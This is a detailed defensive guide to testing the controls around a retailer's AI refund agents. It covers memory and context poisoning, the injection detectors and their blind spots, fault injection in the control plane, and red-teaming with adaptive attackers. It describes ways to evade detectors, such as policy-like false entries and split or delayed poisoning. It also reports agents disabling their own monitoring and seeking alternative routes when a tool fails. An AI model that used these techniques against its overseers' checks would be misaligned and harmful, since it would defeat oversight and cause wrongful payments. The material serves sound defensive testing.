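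The thief may also control the channels that people use to coordinate. During the LiteLLM attack, users warned each other in a public GitHub thread. The project owner's account closed the thread as "not planned", and hundreds of automated accounts flooded it with junk. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the attacker had very likely taken over the owner's account completely, so anyone who took the closure as an all-clear would have been misled.

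To test for these problems, the tester can repeat the drill without the usual chat channel, the engineer who normally replaces keys, or any tool that accepts the old key. The staff may use only what is left, such as printed phone numbers and an emergency account with a separate login. The tester takes the same measurements as before and also notes each point where someone gets stuck. The retailer should do this in staging first, because it may well lock everyone out.

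The gateways need proof that a replacement key is genuine, and a signature from the old key can't prove this, since the thief could sign a replacement too. One solution is a second key that the company keeps offline and uses only to announce new signing keys. The tester should send the gateways two announcements, one signed with the offline key and one signed only with the stolen key. If a gateway accepts the second, a thief can respond to the company's recovery by installing their own key.

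## Testing detectors of poisoned context

An attacker can obtain a payment without a stolen key by planting false claims in what the retailer's agents read or remember. If this context poisoning leads the refund agent to request the money, the agent uses a genuine credential, so the signature check passes.

### Four ways in

| Route | Example at the refund company |
|---|---|
| Retrieved document | A marketplace seller's product page contains a false returns policy |
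| Tool result | A parcel-tracking service returns a comment that a customer wrote |
| Message from another agent | The lookup agent passes on a false claim from an e-mail |
| Stored memory | An agent read one of these last month and saved it as a fact |

Hostile text in a document, tool result or message usually stops affecting an agent when the agent finishes the case, unless the agent saves it. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four ways an agent can save hostile text. It may obey an instruction to remember something, follow a standing rule to save anything useful, summarise a long session, or turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. Only the first requires the hostile text to contain an instruction. One successful write is enough to affect later sessions, because the agent then treats the entry as its own knowledge.

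*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an attacker's PDF describes a payment procedure valid only until June 30. The agent saves the bank details but not the date, and in July it pays the wrong account. A detector that looks for suspicious commands would find little in that PDF.

Early research made the attack look harder than it is. AgentPoison (2024) assumed that the attacker could write directly to the agent's memory or document store, but MINJA (2025) planted entries through ordinary conversation. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) reports a 70% success rate for MINJA under idealised conditions.

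### How long one poisoned result lasts

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) added hostile text to a single tool result and then gave the agent ordinary tasks, in runs of up to 60 sessions. Each session started with a fresh context, so the text could reach later sessions only through memory.

The researchers tuned the text separately for each of five memory systems. With one system, A-MEM, the agent carried out the attacker's aim during the first session in 19% of runs and in at least one later session in 71%, so a test that ended with the first session would have missed most of the harm.

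The agents also spread the poisoned content by saving new entries that repeated it. In 63% of the cases where A-MEM returned poisoned material in a later session, the results included an entry written or altered after the original attack.

Results depended heavily on what else was in memory. In runs that mixed several kinds of work, the attack faded on four of the five systems, but on Letta it still triggered on about 15% of tasks after 30 sessions. When Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations, the attack never worked in a later session on Letta, but it still worked at least once in 45% of runs on Memora. A tester who starts with an empty memory could therefore choose the wrong system.

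### Five kinds of detector

| Detector | How it works | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Content classifier | Scores a text for signs of an attack | False statements that read like ordinary policy |
| Source tracking | Records where each item came from, so that other controls can limit its use | Items that have lost their label, or that come from a compromised trusted source |
| Consistency check | Compares an item with others on the same subject | The first item on a subject, and false items that agree with each other |
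| Marker string | Watches outgoing text for a unique string from a decoy record | Attacks that change a decision without copying the decoy |
| Behaviour monitor | Looks for suspicious sequences of actions | Attacks that resemble normal work |

A marker string might be the reference number of an invented customer. If it appears in an outgoing e-mail, an agent has read and sent a record that no real case needed. Such an alert is rarely false, but the marker would not help detect a planted "standing approval" for refunds.

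Consistency checks need more than one memory to compare. *A-MemGuard*, one such design, works out what each retrieved memory would lead the agent to do and looks for outliers. *MemForm* (2026) tested an adaptation that sets aside any memory with a divergence score above 0.5. The adaptation skips the check when the agent retrieves only one memory, because there is no consensus to compare it with.

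These checks can also reject legitimate content. *The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) reports that A-MemGuard blocked 80% of legitimate compliance documents and still missed half of the paper's attacks.

### Good scores on the wrong test

A detector's score depends on the text used to test it. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared fifteen injection detectors on the kind of text that agents receive from tools.

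Liu first ran the correct tool calls for each benchmark task without an attack, to get outputs known to be harmless. Liu then planted an attack in the data, repeated the same calls, and labeled any output that changed as poisoned. This is a good way to label test items because software often reformats text, so a search for the attack's original wording would miss some poisoned outputs.

The table shows five of the detectors. The first three columns give the share of attacks detected when Liu set each detector to flag 1% of harmless items. BIPIA consists of e-mails, tables and code, while AgentDojo and τ-bench simulate agents at work. The last column gives false alarms at each detector's normal setting.

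| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 29.5% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 6.5% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 10.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 0.6% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

PIGuard has the best score on BIPIA and almost the worst on AgentDojo. Its training data included 1,116 BIPIA items, which had the same form as those in Liu's test but contained none of its attacks. Horizon-Labs trained its detector on text that resembles tool output, and that detector did best on both agent benchmarks.

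PIGuard also gave its maximum danger score to a message confirming that a password had changed. It raised false alarms on 29.5% of outputs, which would have stopped 59.8% of the harmless tasks, because a task involves several outputs and one alarm blocks it. False-alarm rates carried over fairly well between the two agent benchmarks, so a company can usefully test a detector on its own harmless traffic.

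Test attacks can also be too obvious. In *MEMSAD* (2026), a language model that checked new memories caught every planted item because the items contained blunt commands. Ahad and colleagues instead wrote 70 entries that looked like company policy. AprielGuard, a classifier whose training covered memory poisoning, flagged every entry from AgentPoison and MINJA, but 65 of the 70 policy-like entries got past it at every checkpoint.

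### Split and delayed attacks

Some poisoned context is harmless when it arrives. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,227 cases on ten language models. In some cases, a single false entry caused the harm. In others, the attacker split the false claim into several entries that each looked reasonable, or planted an instruction that took effect only in a particular situation, such as preparing a monthly report.

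The table gives the share of cases in which the agent produced the attacker's intended result.

| Defence | Single entry | Split | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 52% | 77% |
| PromptGuard, a content classifier | 13% | 30% | 35% |
| Consistency check before saving | 5% | 23% | 28% |
| Lower ranking for unreliable sources | 44% | 17% | 72% |
| Filter for unusual entries | 41% | 20% | 54% |
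| Last three combined | 4% | 12% | 14% |

The consistency check nearly eliminated the single-entry attacks but did much less against the others. A check that runs when an agent saves an entry cannot detect how that entry will combine with later ones. Ranking unreliable sources lower helped mainly against split attacks, which need several entries to reach the agent together. It hardly affected single-entry attacks, probably because a low-ranked entry can still reach the agent if little else is relevant.

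Combining defences worked best and reduced accuracy on unpoisoned tasks by less than one percentage point. Poison that came through tools or other agents did more harm than poison in users' messages, so scanning only customers' e-mails would miss the more dangerous routes.

### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose 1 item in 10,000 is poisoned, and a detector catches 95% of poisoned items and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million items:

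| | Poisoned | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 100 | 999,900 |
| Alerts | 95 | 9,999 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alerts (0.94%) are real. If each alert takes two minutes to check, staff will spend about 336 hours finding those 95 poisoned items. Staff may well stop reading the alerts carefully, as people do with approval prompts. Dropping every flagged item automatically would save that time but also discard 9,999 harmless items.

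The same detector would look excellent in a test with equal numbers of poisoned and harmless items, where 99% of its alerts would be real. Testers should therefore report the detection and false-alarm rates separately, then calculate the share of real alerts from the company's own estimate of how common poison is:

share of real alerts = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of items that are poisoned, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. In this example, f would have to fall from 1% to about 1 in 10,500 for half of the alerts to be real.

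As a rule of thumb, a tester needs about 30,000 harmless items without a false alarm to be reasonably sure that a detector's false-alarm rate is below 1 in 10,000. Horizon-Labs' detector flagged none of Liu's 339 harmless AgentDojo outputs, but this is compatible with a true rate of almost 1%. On τ-bench, it flagged 0.7%.

A second check helps if its mistakes are unrelated to the first detector's. With the same error rates, it would leave about 90 real alerts and 100 false ones. But the same odd-looking text may well confuse both, so the tester should measure the pair together.

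*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) shows the base-rate problem in a behaviour monitor. The monitor flagged agents that read from memory and then sent something out, which is how many attacks steal data. Ordinary agents also do this routinely, and the false-alarm rate ranged from 24.7% to 57.6%. Even if 1% of cases were attacks, a hundred times the share in the example above, at most 3.85% of alerts would be real. A combined test that also checked the recipient still flagged 45% of legitimate external e-mails. Leong withdrew an earlier recommendation to use the monitor as a first filter.

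In one comparison, the monitor detected the expected sequence in all 80 successful attacks where the agent looked up its memory with a tool, but in none of the 141 where the surrounding software inserted the memory automatically. A company can fix this by logging the automatic reads too.

### Planting the test items

The retailer can test its detectors in staging with 100 planted items, 25 for each route. Each item would cause a refund to one of the retailer's own accounts if an agent acted on it.

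1. Send each item through its normal route. To test stored memory, the tester sends an e-mail and lets an agent save it. Writing straight to the database would skip any check on incoming text.
2. Vary the form. Some items should contain commands and others only false facts, and some should be split or delayed.
3. Vary the wait. An agent might read one item at once, another after a day and another after a month of ordinary cases.
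4. Add 100 harmless items that resemble the poisoned ones, such as a genuine change to the returns policy or a customer who asks staff to disregard an earlier e-mail.
5. Replay about 30,000 ordinary items to measure false alarms.
6. Repeat the test with the detectors off, for comparison.

The results might look like this:

| Route | Detected | Median time to detection | Items causing a wrong refund, detectors off | Same, detectors on | Look-alikes flagged |
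|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document | 21 of 25 | 1 second | 9 | 2 | 7 of 25 |
| Tool result | 18 of 25 | 1 second | 12 | 4 | 3 of 25 |
| Agent message | 7 of 25 | 3 hours | 14 | 12 | 1 of 25 |
| Stored memory | 15 of 25 | 6 days | 16 | 13 | 4 of 25 |

The detectors found 15 of the 25 poisoned memories but prevented only three wrong refunds, because most alerts came after the money had moved. A faster scan would help more here than a more accurate one. For agent messages, the main problem is that the detectors miss the poisoned ones, perhaps because the company scans only text from outside.

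The median detection time covers only the items the detectors found, so it needs to appear next to the number they missed. Otherwise a detector that caught one easy item in a second and missed everything else would look very fast.

### Removing every copy

Finding a poisoned entry is only the start of the repair, because agents may have copied it into summaries, other memories and procedures. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues that repair requires tracing how entries were derived from one another, rather than clearing one storage location.

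*SkillJack* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that turn records of past work into reusable skills. After the researchers deleted the poisoned records, 80.0% of the attacks that worked through those skills still succeeded. They counted an attack as successful when the agent selected a skill that their detectors judged harmful, so this figure doesn't show how often an agent would have completed the harmful action. The skills were also harder to recognise than the records. In one system, a language model flagged 98.5% of the poisoned records but only 11.4% of the skills made from them.

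A clean-up can also remove too much. Chen and colleagues planted false memories in 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and language model, then asked each agent to repair its memory without telling it what was wrong. The agents removed or neutralised the false memory in 86.3% of cases, but did so while keeping all the required good memories in only 56.1%.

Success at this fuller repair ranged from 21% to 93%, and both the lowest and highest rates came from set-ups that used A-MEM. A company therefore has to test its whole set-up rather than rely on a memory system's reputation. An AI model judged most of the results, and it agreed with human annotators about 91% of the time.

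When staff have seen the harm but don't know which memory caused it, they can replay the case repeatedly, leaving out a different memory each time. *MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) combined this method with a search for entries that contradict their neighbours. Removing the most suspicious entries cut the success rate of MINJA attacks on GPT-4o from 70% to zero in one task and from 83.3% to zero in another. Removing the same number of entries at random made no useful difference.

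In those memories, 15% to 20% of the entries were poisoned, far more than most companies would expect. Removing one entry at a time can also fail when several entries support the same false claim, because the remaining ones still cause the harm.

If the retailer knows which source was bad, it can delete everything from that source. Munirathinam (2026) reports in *memorywire* that a record of where each memory came from helped most in recovering a poisoned memory store. But if an agent has merged a false claim into a good memory, the retailer has to delete both or keep both.

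Deleting the evidence is also unwise. *MutMem* (2026) keeps detected items with a label so that staff can study the attack or correct a false alarm. In its test, the system initially gave no warning label to the first passage from each of 100 groups of related attacks, but it relabelled all 100 after later passages revealed the pattern. The retailer could keep such items where its agents cannot read them.

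To test its own clean-up, the retailer can plant a false claim that one customer never has to return goods. The agents work normally for a week, after which the tester tells staff about a single wrong refund and lets them investigate. Once they report that they have finished, the tester:

- repeats the case that caused the wrong refund, and tries it with each agent
- searches summaries, saved procedures and caches for the same meaning in different words, since a unique tag may not survive a rewrite
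- runs cases that depend on 20 known-good memories
- restores the previous day's backup and repeats the first check

Tracing software like Airlock can list the agents that received the claim, and the tester can compare their number with the number of copies that staff found.

### When the detectors miss it

Detection matters less if poisoned text cannot authorise anything. The retailer's gateway accepts approvals only from the approval queue, so a memory entry that reads "standing approval" cannot release a $640 refund. The tester can confirm this by switching off the detectors and checking that the gateway still blocks the refund.

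Source tracking extends this idea to facts. The retailer could require a warehouse record before it treats goods as returned, and not accept a memory that came from a customer's e-mail as proof. This control doesn't have to recognise the e-mail as an attack, but it also applies to honest e-mails, so some legitimate refunds will wait until the warehouse confirms the return.

The source label has to stay with the information, but it is often lost. Ahad and colleagues tested FIDES, a system that tracks how trustworthy data is during a session. When an agent saved a document and read it in a later session, the label had disappeared in 101 of 110 cases, and the attack succeeded in all 101. Storing the label with the memory entry blocked 107 of the 110 attacks.

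A tester can follow one false claim from an e-mail to a summary, then to memory and on to another agent, and check its trust label at every step. If a summary combines the e-mail with company policy, the safe rule is to give the whole summary the e-mail's lower trust level. Over time, this rule can leave much of the memory with low trust, so the tester should also count how many ordinary cases the rule delays.

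The label can also be wrong, and *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that controls based on origin assume the record of origin is trustworthy. If an attacker takes over a supplier's account, the attacker's false delivery report will carry a genuine label. A $40 refund based on that report may pass every rule, so the retailer still needs its spending breaker to limit how many such refunds it pays.

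## Breaking the control plane's own parts on purpose

The spending breaker can limit a loss only while the system that counts spending is working. Like the retailer's other controls, it depends on databases, network connections and clocks, and these sometimes fail. A chaos experiment breaks one of them on purpose to find out what the agents can do while it is broken.

### The method from Netflix

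Netflix's Chaos Monkey program randomly shuts down servers to check that the system starts new ones automatically. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) traces chaos engineering to Netflix's Simian Army, the collection of tools that included Chaos Monkey. Zhang and colleagues describe chaos engineering as fundamentally a way of testing in production.

An experiment has five steps:

1. Define normal behaviour in numbers, such as refunds per hour and the share of them with a log entry.
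2. Predict how those numbers will change when a particular component fails.
3. Break the component within limits, for example at one gateway for ten minutes.
4. Compare the result with the prediction.
5. Stop early if the harm passes a limit chosen beforehand.

A successful experiment can look like an outage. If the retailer predicts that losing the policy engine will stop all refunds, and they all stop, the prediction was right.

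### Finished tasks and working controls

Most published fault-injection studies of agents measure whether an agent still finishes its task when something breaks. A test of the control plane has to measure whether anything forbidden happens. If the policy engine goes down and the gateway lets every request through, the agents finish all their work, so measuring task completion would miss the control's failure.

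The task studies are still useful to someone testing controls. AgentChaos, a tool from Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), alters the responses that agents get from their language models. In tests covering five agent systems, four models and 65 fault settings, the share of tasks solved fell by almost 50 percentage points in the most fragile system. Truncating responses did the most harm, and attempts to diagnose it were right only 4.3% of the time because a shortened response can look complete. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, found a similar pattern in messages between agents. Overall, 20.7% of failures gave no immediate signal, but the share was 76.2% when part of the content was missing.

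If a revocation list loses its second half on the way to a gateway, the gateway can still read the rest and would accept every revoked agent named in the missing half. The tester should send a truncated list and check that the gateway rejects it.

Gupta injected faults into the tools that agents running on older models use for jobs such as booking travel. Agents completed 98.75% of tasks when the faults were all timeouts and 93.75% when they were all rate limits. Each figure covers 80 runs, so the gap is only four runs. Success in the benchmark depends on the final state, such as whether the booking exists. That measure would not by itself show that a control had failed open and let the agent make a forbidden booking.

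In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (October 2026), Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues put fault-injecting software between agents and tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. They matched the mix of faults to incident reports from 1,774 public projects. The average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger of the two models they tested kept no greater share of its score than the smaller one, but both were open models from one family, so this is weak evidence about the best current models.

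In 12.2% of that study's runs with faults switched on, no fault occurred, in some cases because the agent never called a tool. Without those runs, the score falls by 67% rather than 60%. A tester who breaks the policy engine therefore needs evidence that a request arrived while it was broken. Agents on one of the three frameworks usually responded to a failed tool by trying a different one. A refund agent that cannot reach the gateway may look for another way to issue the refund, so the tester should watch the other routes during the outage.

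### What failing open and failing closed cost

The table gives the predicted results of six faults at the retailer.

| Fault | If the control fails open | If it fails closed |
|---|---|---|
| Policy engine slow or down | Refunds go out unchecked, including ones above the price paid | All refunds wait |
| Revocation list out of date | A revoked agent keeps paying until its credential expires | The gateway refuses every agent once the list is too old |
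| Approval service unreachable | A $640 refund goes out without approval | Refunds above $500 wait, and smaller ones continue |
| Log store full | Refunds go out with no record of what allowed them | All refunds wait until someone frees up space |
| Gateway clock slow | Expired credentials and approvals still work | The gateway refuses every credential until its clock is right |
| Monitor silently absent | Refunds continue, and nobody sees the warning signs | Refunds stop until the monitor is back |

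Failing open can look cheaper than failing closed. Suppose agents request 120 refunds an hour, averaging $50 each, and the policy engine normally blocks three of them. If the engine is down for an hour, failing open costs about $150 in wrong refunds, while failing closed delays 117 legitimate ones.

That calculation assumes the outage is unrelated to the requests. An attacker who can crash a fail-open policy engine can switch off the rules, and a fleet of malfunctioning agents might overload the engine just when the company needs it. Shaw found that an agent could reach Oathpost's fail-open path just by sending a very large number. With the rules off, the ten faulty refund agents from the breaker example would pay out $1,000 a minute. Failing closed is the better choice for payments.

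The control plane need not block every action when a check fails. *The Alignment Flywheel* (2026) describes a design that blocks high-risk actions when its safety check times out but may let lower-risk ones proceed, with logging and escalation. The retailer could let agents keep reading orders while payments are blocked. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a control for robots, also authorises a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping motion. The retailer's equivalent is the operator's stop command, which has to work even when the policy engine is down.

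### Faults that produce no error

A fail-closed setting takes effect only if the gateway detects the fault. When the policy engine is down, the gateway gets an error or no answer. An outdated revocation list, a slow clock or a missing monitor causes neither, so the gateway may keep operating normally even though it is configured to fail closed.

Each of these faults needs an extra check. The gateway can refuse to use a revocation list older than, say, one minute, and it can compare its clock with a second source. The monitor can send a regular signal, and a separate system can raise an alarm when the signal stops.

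OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that its agents had weakened safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). That is a good reason to test whether a missing monitor raises an alarm. The retailer can switch off its monitor in staging without telling the on-call staff, then time how long they take to find out. A monitor can also keep running without receiving any data, so a separate test should disconnect its input.

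Reading the logs afterwards is a poor substitute for breaking parts on purpose. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on the records of 275 agent runs, 250 of them with an injected fault. The best model identified the right type of fault only 24.8% of the time. The models had particular trouble finding a safety check that had wrongly passed a forbidden request, even when they could compare the run with a normal one.

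### Two studies of controls under faults

*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) comes closer to testing controls. In November 2026, Xu replayed the same recorded agent requests, some with invalid authority, through several versions of one system, and included runs that crashed partway. The fail-open version carried out all 100 unauthorised actions, and the fail-closed versions carried out none. Those counts follow from how Xu built the versions, but the simplest fail-closed version was also as fast as the fail-open one, which shows that refusing unauthorised requests need not slow down the rest.

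Recovering from crashes took more work. In 200 trials with a crash or a repeated request, each simpler version repeated the action in 117, while the full version never did. The full version recorded each action before starting it and gave it a fixed identifier that the target checked. After a crash, it queried the target to find out whether the action had taken place. When Xu disabled that last step, the system still repeated nothing, but in all 100 crashes it could not determine whether the action had taken place. After a crash, a tester at the retailer should therefore check both how many payments reached the account and whether the control plane's records match.

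The full version ran at about one-seventh of the fail-open version's speed. When it could not save its evidence, it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved. Xu's system saves the evidence after the action, so if the retailer's log store filled up, a refund could be paid but never marked as complete.

Oathpost saves a record of each decision before returning it, and returns no decision if it cannot save the record. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested this with 13 faults, including a crashed database, a frozen policy engine and a full disk. Shaw ran each fault five times. Each run lasted 75 seconds, and in most runs the system was broken for 20 seconds. Clients received 125,112 decisions, counting runs without a fault, and each decision had exactly one matching record.

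Shaw also checked that the test could detect missing records by using a database setting that confirms each entry before it is safely on disk. With this setting, crashes erased the records of seven decisions that clients had already received, including at least one in every run. The log's tamper check still passed because the missing entries were the newest and the rest of the chain was intact.

In a further test, Shaw followed 17,810 calls through to the action. Among agents set to fail closed, no call ran without a recorded permission. These agents lost 199 of 2,183 calls when the database crashed. Agents set to fail open lost none of their 1,888 calls, but 62 ran without a decision, and each left a marker recording this. Oathpost fails open by default, so someone has to choose the safer setting.

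Several of Shaw's results suggest tests for the retailer:

- **Slow components.** Adding 50 milliseconds of delay in each direction between Oathpost and its database was almost as disruptive as crashing the database. Fail-closed agents got answers to 12% of the requests they sent during the slowdown, compared with 10% during the crash.
- **Health checks.** Oathpost's health check kept answering while the service refused nearly every request. It failed only when Shaw killed the service itself.
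- **Lost counters.** When the store that holds spending and rate counters failed, Oathpost treated the counters as zero for fail-open agents. A spending breaker that did this would see no spending at all.
- **Late answers.** Some 4,548 decisions reached the client after its two-second deadline, when it would already have refused the call or run it unchecked. The log therefore lists decisions, not completed actions.

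Shaw ran everything on one laptop and broke one component at a time, but a real outage can disable several at once. If the retailer's spending counter and approval queue share a database, a database crash disables both, so the tester should break them together.

### One experiment on the refund fleet

The retailer is testing what happens when a gateway loses contact with the policy engine. It has already run the test in staging and now runs it in production, on one of its four gateways. Each gateway normally handles about 30 refunds worth $1,500 an hour.

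The tester blocks all traffic between gateway 1 and the policy engine for ten minutes, without closing the connection. This imitates a frozen engine, which can be harder to handle than a crashed one because no error comes back. A timer on the gateway removes the block even if the tester's computer fails. The payment provider also caps gateway 1 at $2,500 for the hour, which limits the loss if every control fails.

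Before, during and after the block, the tester attempts two kinds of refund to one of the retailer's own accounts. One is $11 on a $10 test order, which the rules forbid, and the other is a legitimate refund of $10. Only the $10 refund should go through before and after the block, and neither should go through during it.

The tester ends the experiment early if:

- an $11 refund reaches the account
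- any customer's refund has waited more than 20 minutes
- another gateway starts refusing legitimate refunds
- the tester can no longer see the bank account or the gateway's log.

In any of these cases, the tester takes gateway 1 out of service before reconnecting the policy engine. Otherwise, a gateway that is failing open could keep making payments during the repair.

The results might look like this:

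| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| No test refund goes through during the block | 0 of 40 |
| The gateway refuses each request within 2 seconds | It took 30 seconds |
| On-call staff get an alarm within a minute | No alarm |
| The other three gateways work normally | They did |
| Each delayed customer refund goes out once, within 10 minutes of the repair | All five did |

The gateway failed closed, which supports the most important prediction. Two predictions were wrong, and the problems they revealed are still worth fixing. An agent that waits 30 seconds for a refusal cannot work on anything else, so one broken gateway could tie up much of the fleet. The alarm stayed silent because it checks only whether the gateway is running, much like Oathpost's health check. It should also go off when the share of refused requests jumps.

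After the repairs, the tester repeats the experiment, then tests what happens when the engine crashes and when it restarts with no rules loaded. Oathpost uses an open-source engine that restarts this way after a crash.

### How often to run the experiments

AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* recommends fault-injection experiments at least monthly and quarterly "game days", in which the operations team deliberately causes failures and practises responding to them. AWS sells a fault-injection service and gives no data to support these intervals, but they are a reasonable starting point for a company without a testing schedule.

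Unlike Netflix, AWS advises keeping the experiments out of production. It also recommends written criteria for which fallback each experiment should trigger, how much disruption is acceptable and how long recovery should take. The retailer's criteria should also state which effects must never occur, since a fallback can start on time and still issue the wrong refund.

AWS's *AGENTOPS01-BP03 Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components* adds a quarterly review of the scenarios. It warns that teams most often miss disruptions in which every component is working, such as a late approval. The retailer already tests late approvals by letting a refund request pass its deadline.

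## Red-teaming the controls together

Red-teaming adds an opponent who chooses where to start, combines small weaknesses and learns from each failure. Unlike a crashed policy engine, which stays crashed whatever the gateway does next, someone trying to steal $640 will look at the refusal and try another route.

Known-bad inputs cannot replace this opponent, because training or repeated repairs can teach a control to catch those particular inputs, as PIGuard's uneven scores suggested. If the retailer sends the same unapproved $640 refund every night, a refusal is good evidence that the controls still block that request, but weak evidence about requests nobody has tried.

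### Attackers who adapt

An adaptive attacker studies a defence and changes the attack to suit it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (user attempts to make a model break its rules). They adapted four methods to the defences: gradient-based optimisation, reinforcement learning, automated search and a competition with more than 500 people. Attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the defences, though the original papers had mostly reported success rates near zero.

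Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that this study did not cover rules outside the model that determine which actions are allowed. The retailer's gateway is a control of that kind, so it matters whether such rules hold up better.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite attacks over a few rounds, with each version's success rate as the only feedback. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, five of the ten defences tested had kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more often against four of those five. Against PIGuard, the success rate rose from zero with fixed attacks to 28.0% with adaptive ones. The exception was Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of permissions.

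The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks varies with the model. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful attack of each type, averaged across defences. Switching from fixed to adaptive attacks raised the success rate from 21.7% to 41.8% on one small model and by 11.5 percentage points on another.

Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a security vendor that builds tools like Progent, tested it on a small open model with an attack designed to get around it:

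| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User tasks completed during attacks | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, but that may be as much because the attack was weak as because the defence was strong. The result is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because the adaptive attack used a single handwritten template, and on one of the three sets of tasks no attack worked even without Progent. The agent also completed about two-fifths less work with Progent than without it.

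### How strong, and how many tries

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, November 2026) showed how much a result depends on the attacker. Sixteen AI agents, working in pairs, shared notes while searching for text that would make another agent call an unrelated tool. They had up to 320 tries in each of 100 scenarios.

Gemini 4 Argon was the most robust of the seven models attacked. It resisted in all or nearly all scenarios when the attackers were weaker Gemini models. When the attacker was also Argon, it resisted in 87% of scenarios over the first 150 tries and in 66% over all 320. None of the other six resisted in more than 10% of scenarios over all 320 tries.

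The researchers switched off Google's defences outside the model, so these figures don't measure the complete product. In a smaller test with those defences on, a different attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 tries.

Attackers also did better when they could reuse strategies that had worked. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted Argon's attacks in 35% of scenarios when Argon had no saved strategies, but in only 5% when Argon could save each success and reuse the idea in later scenarios. A company that hires a new red team every year without sharing the previous team's notes is probably underestimating a persistent attacker.

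A low success rate per attempt can still add up to many successful attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%, and 8,648 attacks succeeded.

The effect of persistence is also hard to predict from the first try. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, now an old model, in which attacks in coding tasks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the success rate with a hundred attempts would be 99%. Some scenarios are presumably much harder than others, so the red team has to make repeated attempts and plot the success rate against the number of attempts.

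Most of this research tests models or individual defences. Gray Swan, the company behind the competition, is now running a three-week bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the bounty covers production agents and the software around them. That is closer to what the retailer needs to test.

### Agreeing on the attack

The retailer and its red team should settle five things in writing before they start:

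| To agree | The retailer's choice |
|---|---|
| Forbidden effect | A refund reaches someone who is not entitled to it |
| Starting access | One customer account and one marketplace seller's account |
| Starting knowledge | The refund rules, a diagram of the control plane and a list of its detectors |
| Limits | Two weeks, in staging first; payments only to test accounts the company owns, up to $5,000 in total; no attacks on the payment provider or on employees' personal accounts |
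| Stop signal | A phone call with a code word, which either side can make |

The red team's goal is the forbidden effect, which is deliberately defined without mentioning any control. If the goal were "get past the approval gate", the team would have no reason to look for the old finance script or to try a $40 refund that satisfies every rule but goes to someone who returned nothing. Narisetty and colleagues say the next thing to test is attacks that use only authorised actions.

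Giving the red team inside knowledge saves it the time a real attacker could spend finding things out. Nasr and colleagues likewise assumed that attackers know how a defence works. Knowledge makes a difference. When Kurakin and colleagues let a weaker attacker read Argon's reasoning, Argon's resistance fell from 100% to 92%. A second round with only public information can show how much the retailer relies on secrecy.

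Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user named no action and left the agent to follow any instructions in the content. The retailer's tests should so include open-ended requests, such as "deal with this customer's e-mail", as well as specific ones, such as "refund order 1182".

Both sides should try the stop signal once before the attack begins. When someone uses it, the red team stops and hands over a list of everything it has planted, because a false memory entry left in place could cause wrong refunds weeks later.

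### Scoring the attempts

For each attempt, the red team records which control stopped it, which control detected it and how long staff took to respond. Suppose the team makes 200 attempts in staging:

| What stopped the attempt | Attempts | Detected | Usual source of the alert | Median time to a response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model, which never requested the refund | 148 | 6 | Poisoned-context detector | 2 hours |
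| The policy engine | 30 | 3 | Log monitor | 50 minutes |
| An employee in the approval queue | 12 | 2 | The employee | 10 minutes |
| The spending breaker | 6 | 6 | The breaker's alarm | 8 minutes |
| Nothing: the money moved | 4 | 1 | Poisoned-context detector | 3 hours |

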